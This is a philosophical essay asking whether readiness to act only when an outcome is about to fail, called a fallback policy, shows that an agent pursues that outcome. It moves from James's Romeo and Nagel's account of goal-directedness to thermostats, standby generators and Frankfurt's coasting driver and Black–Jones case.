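# Does acting only when an outcome is about to fail show that an agent pursues it?

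## What a fallback policy is and what it might show

Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to identify goal-directed behaviour by what a creature does when something gets in its way. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo. The filings move straight towards the magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but he will climb a wall or find another route to reach her. James gave a second example of air bubbles and a frog beneath an upturned jar under water. The bubbles rise and stay trapped in the jar, while the frog swims about until it finds the rim and gets out. Romeo and the frog keep the same goal but change how they pursue it, and James made the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, his criterion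 for the presence of mind.

Romeo moves from the start, so an onlooker can at least see which way he is heading. It is harder to tell what other agents are pursuing. A mother lets her daughter tie her own shoes, watches, and reaches down only if the knot comes undone. She has a fallback policy for the tied shoe, meaning that she does nothing while the outcome is on course and acts to bring it about when it is about to fail. It is natural to infer that she wants the shoe tied, since otherwise it is hard to see why she would act at just that moment. The fallback test is the inference from an agent's fallback policy for an outcome to the claim that the outcome is one of the agent's goals.

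Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, developed a closely related idea in the philosophy of economics. He asked how economists can explain everyday conduct by self-interest when people plainly act out of friendship, good manners and habit. He answered that self-interest is a "standby cause". People run on a sort of cultural autopilot until a choice threatens to seriously harm their interests. Then they think of their own advantage and generally act on it. Pettit compared this to a ball rolling along a straight line between two rows of posts that would push it back if it strayed. The posts explain why the ball's course is resilient, meaning that it would have stayed on the line under many disturbances that never came, but they do not explain why the ball set off or why it is still rolling straight.

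Pettit's comparison supports the fallback test by showing that a cause can be important to an agent's conduct even if it doesn't show in what the agent does on an ordinary day. But it also weakens the test, because the posts restore the ball's course without having any interest in where it goes.

### The policy in symbols

Call the outcome G. In a given situation, let p be the probability that G comes about if the agent does nothing, let q be the probability of G if the agent takes the most helpful action open to it, and let t be a threshold. The agent has a fallback policy for G if it acts when, and only when,

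p < t and q > p,

and the action it then takes raises the probability of G. With a threshold of 0.8, the mother leaves alone a bow that has a 95% chance of holding and reaches for one that has a 30% chance. If the lace has snapped and nothing she could do would help, she stays where she is.

The threshold need not be arbitrary. Suppose the agent values G at V and loses c by acting. Acting is worthwhile when Vq − c is greater than Vp, or when p is less than q − c/V. If the action is sure to work, q is 1 and the threshold is 1 − c/V. A mother who loses a fifth as much by bending down as she gains from the tied shoe therefore has a threshold of 0.8. We should expect an agent that pursues G to wait if it loses something by acting, so idleness alone is not a sign of indifference. However, we can infer only the ratio of c to V from the threshold. A mother who waits until the last second may care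 little about the shoe, or she may care a good deal about her daughter learning to tie it and not want to interrupt the lesson. The formula also doesn't require the agent to weigh anything, since a habit or a spring could produce behaviour of the same form.

Someone who sees an agent follow such a policy might draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the agent has some goal, meaning an outcome towards which its behaviour is directed, whether or not the agent represents it. A stronger conclusion is that the goal is G. The mother may want the shoe tied, but she may instead want to leave the house on time, to keep her daughter from falling, or to look attentive in front of the grandparents. On most mornings, any of these goals would lead her to reach for the same lace at the same moment. The strongest conclusion is that the agent intends G, meaning that it has settled on bringing G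 about.

An experiment that James recounts shows how different having a goal can be from having an intention. If an experimenter irritates the right knee of a headless frog with acid, the right foot wipes the acid off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger mechanism would have left the stump waving in the air (as sometimes happens), so the leg must have moved for the purpose of wiping. James reported their argument without endorsing it. The switch of legs is decent evidence that the movements are directed at removing the acid, but it is much harder to believe that a headless frog intends anything.

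### Repair, removal and redundancy

To draw any of these conclusions from the policy, an onlooker has to ask what the agent would do in other situations. Three such questions matter most.

The repair question is whether the agent would act to restore the outcome if it were about to fail. The mother would, and that is most of what it means to have a fallback policy. The question also comes up in the theory of intentional action. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the result, but he did not let go intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes one family of replies that attribute the problem to a lack of sensitivity, because the climber's hands would not have adjusted if the rope had been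 stickier. On that view, a "no" to the repair question counts against an intention, but a "yes" does not establish one, since the answer is also "yes" for the headless frog, which has no intentions.

The removal question is whether the agent would still perform the act if the act did not produce the outcome. Suppose the lace is so worn that no knot will hold, and the mother knows it. If she still kneels and fiddles with it, she has some aim other than a tied shoe, perhaps her daughter's company. Writers on double effect, the principle that one may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that one may not cause as a means, often call this the counterfactual test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a standard pair of cases in which two doctors give the same large dose of morphine, one to relieve pain while foreseeing an earlier death, the other to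 bring the death about. (The entry notes that the medical premise is mistaken.) If the patient lives on, only the doctor who wanted the death has failed. The legal philosopher Antony Duff similarly says in his chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* that an action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur, whereas it is irrelevant whether a foreseen side effect occurs.

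Questions of this form can also distinguish the reason a person acts on from her other reasons. Löhrer and Sehon, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, imagine that Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, she ate it for her health.

The redundancy question is whether the agent would still perform the act if the outcome were certain to come about anyway. If an older brother is already crouching to retie the shoe, a mother who wanted only for it to be tied can stay in her chair. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using this question. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if some other act would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice waters her plants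 but would no longer want to if they were guaranteed to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were guaranteed the money, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

The approximation needs repairs, two of which matter for any agent with a fallback policy. The first is for agents that act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough to make her give. If one benefit were guaranteed, she might still give for the other two, although she intended all three. Ward and colleagues therefore let the guarantee cover a set of outcomes together, and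 they require the smallest sufficient set so that side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter, don't count as intended. The second repair accounts for the agent's beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, so the question has to be about the world as the agent believes it to be.

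The removal and redundancy questions usually give the same answer, but they differ in a case modeled on one by the moral philosopher Frances Kamm. A man gives a dinner because he likes company. His guests always wash up afterwards, and he would stop inviting them if they didn't, so the removal question suggests that clean dishes are one of his goals. Yet he would still give the dinner if the dishes were certain to be clean whatever he did. The redundancy question gives the better answer here, because the guests' help is a condition of his entertaining but not his reason for it.

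If an agent satisfied the definition of a fallback policy for G in every possible situation, the answers to all three questions would follow from the definition. The agent would act when G was failing and it could help, and it would stay idle when G was safe or too late to save. But nobody observes every situation. An onlooker sees only a handful of mornings, and on nearly all of them the shoe was tied, the departure was prompt and the child was unhurt.

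### What the observations can separate

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. The odds on one hypothesis against another, after an observation, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Compare a mother who has the goal of a tied shoe with one who is indifferent to it. While the knot holds, both sit still. Sitting still has a probability of 1 on either hypothesis, the ratio is 1, and a hundred such mornings leave the odds where they started. (Those mornings do count against a mother who reties every shoe whether it needs it or not. They are silent only between the goal and indifference.)

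A mother's response to a failed knot is more informative. Suppose a mother with the goal repairs 90% of failed knots, while an indifferent one, who occasionally reaches down out of restlessness, repairs 10%. Each repair multiplies the odds that she has the goal by 9, so three repairs multiply them by 729. An observer who began at a thousand to one against the goal would end at about 1.4 to one against. If the mother then let a fourth failure pass, the combined factor would fall to 81. These numbers are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent of one another given either hypothesis. Three slips of the same lace in one hurried minute would violate that assumption.

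But the factor of 729 applies only to the comparison with indifference. Suppose a mother has no goal concerning the shoe, only a habit of grabbing any loose lace within reach. If the habit fires on 90% of failed knots, three repairs raise the odds of habit over indifference by the same 729, and no number of similar repairs will change the odds between goal and habit. A case where goal and habit would lead to different conduct can change them. Suppose the lace snaps and someone has to hunt through the kitchen drawers for string. If a mother with the goal would do so 60% of the time and one with only the habit 5%, a single search multiplies the odds of goal over habit by 12. Romeo's wall and the frog's missing foot are cases of this sort, which is why they persuade in a way that another straight walk towards Juliet would not.

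A sceptic can always add a clause to the rule: grab loose laces, and if one snaps, fetch string. The longer rule fits the new observation as well as the goal does, but nobody had any reason to expect the added clause beforehand. After many such additions, the rule is a much less likely starting hypothesis than the single goal whose predictions it matches. How quickly this happens depends on how varied the failures are, and hardly at all on how many there have been. Variety matters in the same way when telling rival goals apart. To learn whether the mother wants the shoe tied or wants to leave on time, an onlooker needs to watch her on a morning when she has nowhere to go.

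### Three views of what the policy would be evidence for

Even a perfect record of repairs would not settle whether the agent intends the outcome, because philosophers disagree about what an intention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that Elizabeth Anscombe, who published her book *Intention* in 1957, saw no need for a separate mental state behind the act. She approached intentional action through a special sense of the question "Why?" and through practical knowledge, the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing. On her approach, what the mother could answer if asked why she was sitting there matters at least as much as what she does when the knot slips.

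Michael Bratman treats intention as a state of mind that can't be reduced to any combination of desire and belief. A person may want clean teeth and believe that visiting the dentist is the way to get them, but still not go until she intends to. An intention settles what she will do, controls her conduct, and plays further roles in planning, so a readiness to act when an outcome is about to fail would be one of several signs of intention.

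Dispositional accounts define goal-directedness by how a system would behave under disturbance, that is, by its persistence and plasticity, regardless of what the system thinks or says. A readiness to repair is then part of having the goal, so the fallback test is close to sound, at least as a test for goals. James also judged by behaviour, but he held that an intelligent agent's idea of the end, before it is reached, helps to determine what the agent does. Dispositional accounts drop that requirement, so they have to count as goal-directed many devices that nobody would expect to have ideas.

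## Thermostats and standby generators

A hospital's standby generator is one such device, and it can sit idle for months. A relay monitors the mains voltage. If the voltage stays below, say, 85% of its normal level for a few seconds, the relay starts a diesel engine and a switch connects the wards to the generator. When the mains supply returns, the switch reconnects the wards to it and the engine stops. It is hard to think of a purer fallback policy, since the generator powers the lights only during a power cut, when it is their only source of power.

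A thermostat works much like a standby generator. It leaves the heating off while the room is warm enough and switches it on when the temperature falls below a set point. It has to act far more often than the generator, perhaps several times an hour in winter. The heating also warms the metal strip that switched it on, whereas the generator's engine doesn't affect the mains voltage that its relay measures.

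### Feedback from the goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) built a theory of purpose on loops like the thermostat's. The essay grew out of war work by Wiener and Bigelow, who, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock doesn't qualify, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no particular final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, since people can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target does, and the essay calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

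The torpedo has negative feedback, which means that how far it is off target controls what it does next. The thermostat has it too, because it turns the heating on when the temperature falls below the set point and off when the temperature reaches it. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. But they also allowed for purposeful acts that run without feedback once started, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is over before the frog could use its eyes to correct it.

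A simple generator is more like the frog's strike than like the torpedo. If someone cut the cable between the engine and the wards, the engine would keep running while the wards stayed dark. A controller with a second sensor on the wards' side of the switch would detect the fault and could switch to a spare cable. The two machines behave identically in ordinary power cuts, but only the second gets feedback on whether the wards have power, which is the outcome the hospital bought it for.

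### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 tried to identify goals by patterns of behaviour rather than by a particular mechanism. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that Sommerhoff wanted one account for people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Braithwaite's central idea was plasticity. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes, as a falcon does when it heads for its prey from any corner of a field. Braithwaite called the range of circumstances in which a system would reach the outcome its "variancy".

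Ernest Nagel, who defended this approach in a 1961 book and in lectures in 1977, paired plasticity with persistence. A persistent system compensates for disturbances, within limits, and so stays on course for the outcome. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate, so the repair question is about persistence. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water faster when there is too much and the muscles release more when there is too little.

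A ball in a bowl is plastic and persistent too. Nagel admitted that the two properties turn up in "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium, and he didn't want to attribute goals to all of them. He therefore added Sommerhoff's condition that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within limits, any value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant. The most promising reading, which Nagel settled on in 1977, is that the disturbance must be independent of the correction, apart from any link that the system itself sets up between them.

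The ball reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, so it is plastic. It also rolls back after a nudge, so it is persistent, at least for nudges too weak to send it over the rim. But it fails the third condition, because its displacement fixes the force that returns it. In a round bowl, the force along the surface on a ball of weight W at an angle θ from the bottom is W sin θ, which at 30 degrees is half its weight. Given gravity and the shape of the bowl, no other force is possible at that angle.

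The thermostat is plastic, because it can bring a room to 20°C from 15°C or from 18°C. It is also persistent, because the heating runs for longer if somebody opens a window. If the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, a two-kilowatt heater can hold it at 20°C until the temperature outside falls below freezing. The room's temperature and the heater's state are independent in the sense that the heater can be on or off in a room at 12°C if the metal strip is disconnected. In a working thermostat, however, a cold strip guarantees that the heater is on. Andrew Woodfield had raised this sort of difficulty with Nagel's earlier wording, which is why Nagel made an exception for links that the system sets up. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Once someone unhitches the governor, the engine can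 run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms.

The generator restores the supply whether a fallen tree, a blown transformer or a fault at the power station caused the cut. That makes it plastic, although it has only one route to the outcome. The power cut is the disturbance and starting the engine is the compensating change, so the generator is persistent for as long as the fuel lasts. While it runs, a governor also feeds the engine more fuel when the wards draw more power. Persistence depends on what a system would do, so a generator that goes twenty years without a power cut is still persistent. The generator passes the independence condition most easily, because the mains can fail without the engine starting, for example when the starter battery is flat.

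So the thermostat and the generator pass and the ball fails, as Nagel wanted. The independence condition also explains why the ball doesn't have a fallback policy. Such a policy depends on the chance of the outcome if the agent does nothing. An engineer can find that chance for the generator by pulling out the starter fuse, but a ball halfway up the side of a bowl has no way of doing nothing.

Bedau argues that the ball passes Nagel's test after all. If someone smashes the bowl, displacing the ball no longer produces a restoring force, just as the temperature no longer controls the heater once someone disconnects the strip. The ball's return therefore also depends on how the system is put together. A defender of Nagel could reply that the restoring force in a smashed bowl is always zero, whereas a disconnected heater can still be on or off. But that reply would not work for a bowl of soft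 clay, which someone could mould to give any slope at any point.

Bedau argues that other versions of the condition also fail. Requiring at least two independent variables admits a pendulum on a rubber band, since its length varies with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces admits a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet. Requiring those forces to be coordinated as well excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood. Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which still isn't goal-directed. Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded the ball differently, by counting as purposeful only objects that supply the energy for their own behaviour. But they also classed the flight of a soaring bird as passive, even though the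 bird may well be hunting.

### Goals that are missing or out of reach

Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties in 1963 with the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole. One arises when there is no mouse. If purpose requires signals from the goal, the cat then has no purpose, because nothing in the hole can send them. Okasha gives the similar case of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. This problem of the missing goal object is serious for torpedoes and cats, but it hardly affects the generator, because its supposed goal is a condition of the building, not an object that might be absent.

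Scheffler's second difficulty, that of multiple goals, also applies to the generator. The cat's crouch fits the goal of catching a mouse or a bird, and the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. An idle generator is likewise compatible with the goal of keeping the wards lit and with the goal of having an engine running whenever the mains are dead. The redundancy question can separate these two goals, which ordinary power cuts can't. Suppose the hospital installs a bank of batteries that takes over the moment the mains fail. The wards are now certain to stay lit, but the simple generator starts anyway. It also keeps running when someone cuts its cable, although it no longer lights anything. On this evidence, its behaviour is directed at a running engine, and lit wards are the usual consequence. The generator with a sensor on the wards' side could behave differently in both cases.

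A thermostat similarly regulates the temperature of its metal strip, while its owner cares about the temperature of the room, so holding an ice pack against the strip will make the room overheat. The philosopher Larry Wright drew a distinction of this kind for freshwater plankton, which move up and down over the day. He thought that experiments with artificial light would show that the movement's goal was a constant level of light, while its function was to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology, saying the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but accepts that a behaviour's goal and its function can differ in this way.

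A third difficulty concerns systems that never succeed. Lowell Nissen called the early theories "trial and success" theories because they inferred a system's goal from the outcomes it had already reached. Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves described a machine with badly damped feedback that turns towards a moving light, overshoots, overcorrects, and swings wider and wider until it misses. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water as they raise it to their mouths. It would be odd to deny such a machine a goal because it fails. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) observe that most acorns end up as food for squirrels, and that if lions always caught their gazelles we would have no use for the word "try". But a generator with water in its fuel tank cranks at every power cut and never lights a bulb, so its past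 outcomes give no sign that its goal is to keep the wards lit.

The obvious reply is to judge the system by what would have happened without the obstacle. With clean diesel, the generator would have powered the wards, and if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. Woodfield described this revision, though he did not hold the theory. Tugby thinks it gives the theory its best chance, but argues that it faces the same counterexamples as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility by what an object would do if struck.

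In one kind of counterexample, the test destroys the property it is supposed to reveal. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine that cuts off the power the instant a conductor touches the wire, so that no current flows. Tugby's cat loses interest in the mouse because its owner produces some salmon just as the mouse comes out. Similarly, a single lightning strike could bring down the mains and burn out a generator's relay. The generator was ready until that moment, yet the answer to the repair question is "no". David Lewis responded by stipulating that the object keeps the relevant internal properties for the length of the test. This deals with the lightning, but not with a snowdrift that blocks the engine's air intake and leaves everything inside the machine intact.

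The opposite mistake is also possible. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes such an irritating noise when struck that a man nearby rips it apart. The hospital's equivalent is an old engine with no relay and a night watchman beside it. If the mains failed, the engine would run, but only because the watchman would start it, so the fallback policy belongs to him rather than the engine. Douglas Ehring describes a bird of prey that aims to kill but misjudges its strike so regularly that it only wounds. Its behavior in other situations would suggest the wrong goal as strongly as its past behavior does.

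Tugby argues that we can't rule out all such interference by listing the possible obstacles, because nobody could list them all. And if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, the theory amounts to the claim that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. A more promising idea, which he credits to David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, is that an object has a disposition if it gives the response in a suitable proportion of cases, as a generator might by starting in 98 of 100 varied power cuts. Tugby himself suggests that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, a kind of power, which explains how the system would behave rather than consisting in that behaviour. This leaves open how much plasticity and persistence such a power requires. In *Teleology*, Tugby is willing to consider even the water cycle a goal-directed system.

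These counterexamples count more against the definition than against the fallback test. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is, and the test addresses only the second question. Even if repairs are only a symptom of a goal, they can be good evidence for it, and the lightning strike is a false negative of the kind that any test produces. The watchman is more worrying because he produces a false positive. An onlooker who sees only the engine would attribute the watchman's policy to it, and more power cuts wouldn't reveal the mistake unless one happened on the watchman's night off.

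### History and inner states

Wright used a system's history to determine its goal. On his account, a behaviour is for the sake of an outcome if it tends to bring the outcome about and occurs because it tends to do so. The ball's rolling tends to take it to the bottom of the bowl, but that tendency isn't why it rolls. The generator starts when the mains fail because an engineer chose a circuit that tends to keep wards lit. Wright's account therefore rules out the ball in one step and gives the right goal to the generator with water in its tank. However, it also implies that a generator identical in every part, but formed by accident in a scrapyard, would have no goal. Philosophers in Nagel's tradition would say it has one, since they look only at how the system is now organised. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports Nagel's further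 complaint that Wright treated natural selection too much like selection by a conscious agent. That complaint doesn't apply to generators, because conscious agents do select their circuits.

Woodfield appealed instead to inner states. He held that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole develops into a frog without anything in its genes that resembles a desire. Okasha thinks a more modest version might survive, in which a system represents its goal internally, compares that goal with the actual state and acts to reduce the difference. This version accounts for the cases of the dried-up stream and the empty mousehole, because a system can represent something that isn't there.

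A thermostat nearly fits this description, with its dial position as the inner state. Tugby doubts that systems so simple can literally represent anything. But even if they can, the only setting inside the simple generator is a threshold for the mains voltage, and no part of the machine corresponds to lit wards. An account based on inner states therefore leads to the same conclusion as the battery experiment about what the generator's behaviour is directed at, while Wright's appeal to history leads to a different one.

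### The designer's goal and the generator's own

One way to describe this disagreement is that the designer's goal is lit wards and the generator's is a running engine. Philosophers in Nagel's tradition accept that a device's goal can differ from its designer's. Rosenblueth and Wiener noted in 1950 that a weapon might be organised so as to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Similarly, a careless electrician might cross a thermostat's wires so that it heats the room when the room is already hot. The electrician's goal is still 20°C, but the thermostat now drives the temperature as high as the heater can take it. Tugby adds that using the designer's intentions to explain the device's goal would only explain one purpose by another.

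However, crossed wires are a fault, and it is hard to see how the behaviour alone could make them one. Bedau raises the general problem that a defective system may be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. He proposes that a goal-directed system must be of value to something, or at least that someone must have believed or intended it to be. A ball in a bowl on a shelf has no goal, but it becomes part of a goal-directed system if a surveyor uses it to test whether a surface is steady, or if an animal has such an organ for balance. The physics is the same in each case. By this standard, the generator is goal-directed because patients need light.

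Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, set a more demanding standard for a system's own norms. They ground them in self-maintenance. A heart ought to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on its pumping, and the heart in turn depends on them. A generator does not keep itself in existence by starting, so on this view any standard for its success comes from outside. (Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction, between movements that a creature guides and movements that some mechanism inside it guides.)

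On Daniel Dennett's view, it matters much less whether the goal is the generator's own. Okasha explains that Dennett sees no sharp distinction between genuine intentionality and behaviour that is merely as if it came from beliefs and desires. To treat something as having beliefs and desires is to take the "intentional stance" towards it, and for Dennett the only question is whether doing so is useful. The generator then has the goal of keeping the wards lit to the extent that we predict its behaviour well by assuming it does, and there is no further fact about whether the goal is really its own.

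Those who regard goal talk as only heuristic agree that it can be useful, but they think there is a further fact about whether something really has goals. In their view, people have them and machines, including the generator, only behave as if they did. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that we project goals onto much of nature. The processes that philosophers group together as goal-directed, from the growth of embryos to the running of engines, work in very different ways, and psychologists have found that people tend from a young age to see purposes where there are none. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalled that physicists before Newton considered falling bodies and rising smoke to be goal-directed, and he left open whether the modern distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

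No experiment on the generator could decide between Dennett and the heuristic view, since they predict the same behaviour. Okasha makes the same point about animals, arguing that empirical work can't detect a difference that never shows in behaviour. But on both views, talk of goals is justified if it is useful, and we can check whether it is. In ordinary power cuts, "it keeps the wards lit" and "it starts when the mains voltage is below 85%" predict the generator's behaviour equally well. When there are batteries in the basement, or someone has cut the cable, only the second predicts correctly.

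Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, are a similar case. They make long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way, and they appear to scan the ground and plan the route first. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines in their field of view, and Okasha says that describing the behaviour as planning would have made this rule harder to discover. But if the generator had sensors on every ward, a second engine, a spare cable and a routine for shutting off the laundry when power is short, the rules needed to predict it would become as unwieldy as the sceptic's rule about laces, and "it keeps the wards lit" would be a more useful description.

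## A driver coasting downhill and a watcher who never has to act

A generator that stands idle all summer isn't doing anything, whatever goal we attribute to it, but a person can apparently be doing something while making no move. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known example in *The Problem of Action* (1978), where he tried to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. A car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and its driver never intervenes because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

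The driver has a fallback policy for keeping the car on course. If Frankfurt is right, such a policy can make what happens an agent's own doing even if he never has to use it. That is a stronger claim than saying the outcome is one of his goals. But nine years earlier, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt had described a man called Black who also stands ready to act, and who matters to the story only because he never does.

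### Guidance without intervention

Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour is close to Nagel's account of goals. Behaviour is purposive if its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, and if whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. The second clause resembles Nagel's independence condition. A gust of wind explains why the car drifts towards the verge, but the wheel then turns the other way because of the driver. The adjustments need not happen, as long as they would if the behaviour were in danger of going off course. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, calls this a passive form of control. He points out that explaining action by control would be circular if controlling the car were itself something the driver did.

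Many purposive movements of a person's body are not his actions. His pupils widen when the light fades, and they would adjust again if it faded further, but he doesn't widen them. Frankfurt therefore distinguished movements that the agent guides from movements that some mechanism within him guides, and counted only the first kind as actions. Having a fallback policy doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since the pupil reflex has one too. We must already know which of the driver's adjustments are his own rather than only his body's.

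Frankfurt was arguing against causal theories of action, which have dominated the field since Davidson's 1963 essay. On such a theory, a movement is an action if the agent's desires and beliefs both make sense of it and cause it in the right way. Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, sets out Frankfurt's objections. If a causal theory is true, an action and a mere happening could be alike in themselves and differ only in what came before them. A woman who knows that she is raising her arm would have to know it by understanding how the movement came about, not by being aware of what is happening now. Frankfurt also complained that causal theorists look at an earlier time instead of at the event they want to explain. He accepted that actions have causes, but denied that any particular kind of causal history is part of their nature.

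Frankfurt's view is supported by some cases where the right causes produce the wrong kind of event. Davidson's climber wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. In another case, a gunman's shot kills his enemy only because it wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. Di Nucci observes that the agent lacks control in both cases. However, many causal theorists now say that an intention must guide and sustain a movement for as long as it lasts. This places a cause at the time of the action, which is the period Frankfurt wanted to examine. They can then say that the driver coasts because his intention to coast keeps his hands still.

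Alfred Mele, a causal theorist, went further and argued that an agent needn't be ready or able to intervene. In one of two cases of his that Carter describes, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver the moment he decided to touch the controls. The driver never decides to, and Mele thinks he is coasting intentionally although he couldn't have intervened. The demon resembles C. B. Martin's machine, which cuts off the power whenever a conductor touches the wire, and a defender of Frankfurt could say that the driver has all the skills he needs and the demon only prevents him from using them. But Frankfurt also required the driver to be in a position to use those skills, and with the demon waiting he isn't. The case is a good objection to that requirement, even if the driver still counts as ready to intervene.

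In Mele's other case, a reckless driver has decided to coast and not intervene, whatever happens. Carter replies that readiness should mean only the ability to intervene, which this driver has, because his brakes work and he isn't paralysed. But a front-seat passenger is also able to grab the wheel, and that doesn't make him the driver. Ability isn't enough for a fallback policy either, because such a policy requires that the agent would actually act.

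Carter's continuation of the story is more helpful. The reckless driver, now suicidal, is coasting towards a cliff when he sees his family standing across the road and stamps on the brakes. He had not intended to stop, but he was someone who would stop for them. So a person can be disposed to intervene without having formed an intention to, and an onlooker who sees him intervene can't tell whether he planned it.

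### Black and Jones

Frankfurt's 1969 paper attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, which Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* specifies as killing a man called Smith. Black would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is clearly going to decide against the killing, Black will make sure that he decides to kill Smith and does it. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and Black never has to do anything. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise.

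Black needs a way to know what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. Black also needs a way to force the result. Vihvelin lists some options in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*: a threat that would panic Jones into acting, a drug or hypnosis that would give him an irresistible desire, or a device that would control his body like a puppet's.

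In the notation for fallback policies, let G be the outcome that Jones kills Smith. While Jones's face shows that he will do it, p is close to 1 and Black does nothing. If his face shows the opposite, p drops close to 0, and Black acts because he believes that q is close to 1. The driver's policy has the same form, where G is the car staying on course. Yet we say that the driver is driving but not that Black is killing Smith.

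### Why the driver drives and Black doesn't kill

If we can count the car's movement as the driver's, we need more than the fact that Jones's finger, not Black's, pulls the trigger to justify not counting Jones's movement as Black's. Frankfurt did define an action as a bodily movement guided by the agent, but gravity is moving the car, not the driver's body. Someone whose radio-controlled car is rolling down a garden path, with his thumb over the brake, is in charge of it in much the same way from thirty metres away.

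The difference between the two cases doesn't seem to depend on who began the process, although the driver presumably let off the handbrake at the top of the hill, while Jones got the idea of killing Smith by himself. Suppose instead that the handbrake fails while the driver is asleep at the wheel, and he wakes to find the car rolling safely down the road. If he sits up and watches the bends, he is driving from then on, even though he didn't start the car rolling. That is what we should expect if Frankfurt is right that an action's history isn't part of its nature. Similarly, if Black had started the process by leaving a gun on Jones's table, we would blame Black for that, but Jones would still be the one who killed Smith.

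The most important difference seems to be that Jones is an agent and gravity isn't. Suppose Jones is sleepwalking towards Smith's bedroom with a knife, and Black is ready to turn him back if he wanders off the path. Nobody except Black is now guiding Jones's movements, and it is much more tempting to say that Black is using Jones to kill Smith. We can make the opposite change to the car by putting a learner at the wheel and an instructor beside her with his own brake pedal. The instructor may be just as ready to brake as the lone driver was, but the learner is driving as long as she coasts competently down the hill.

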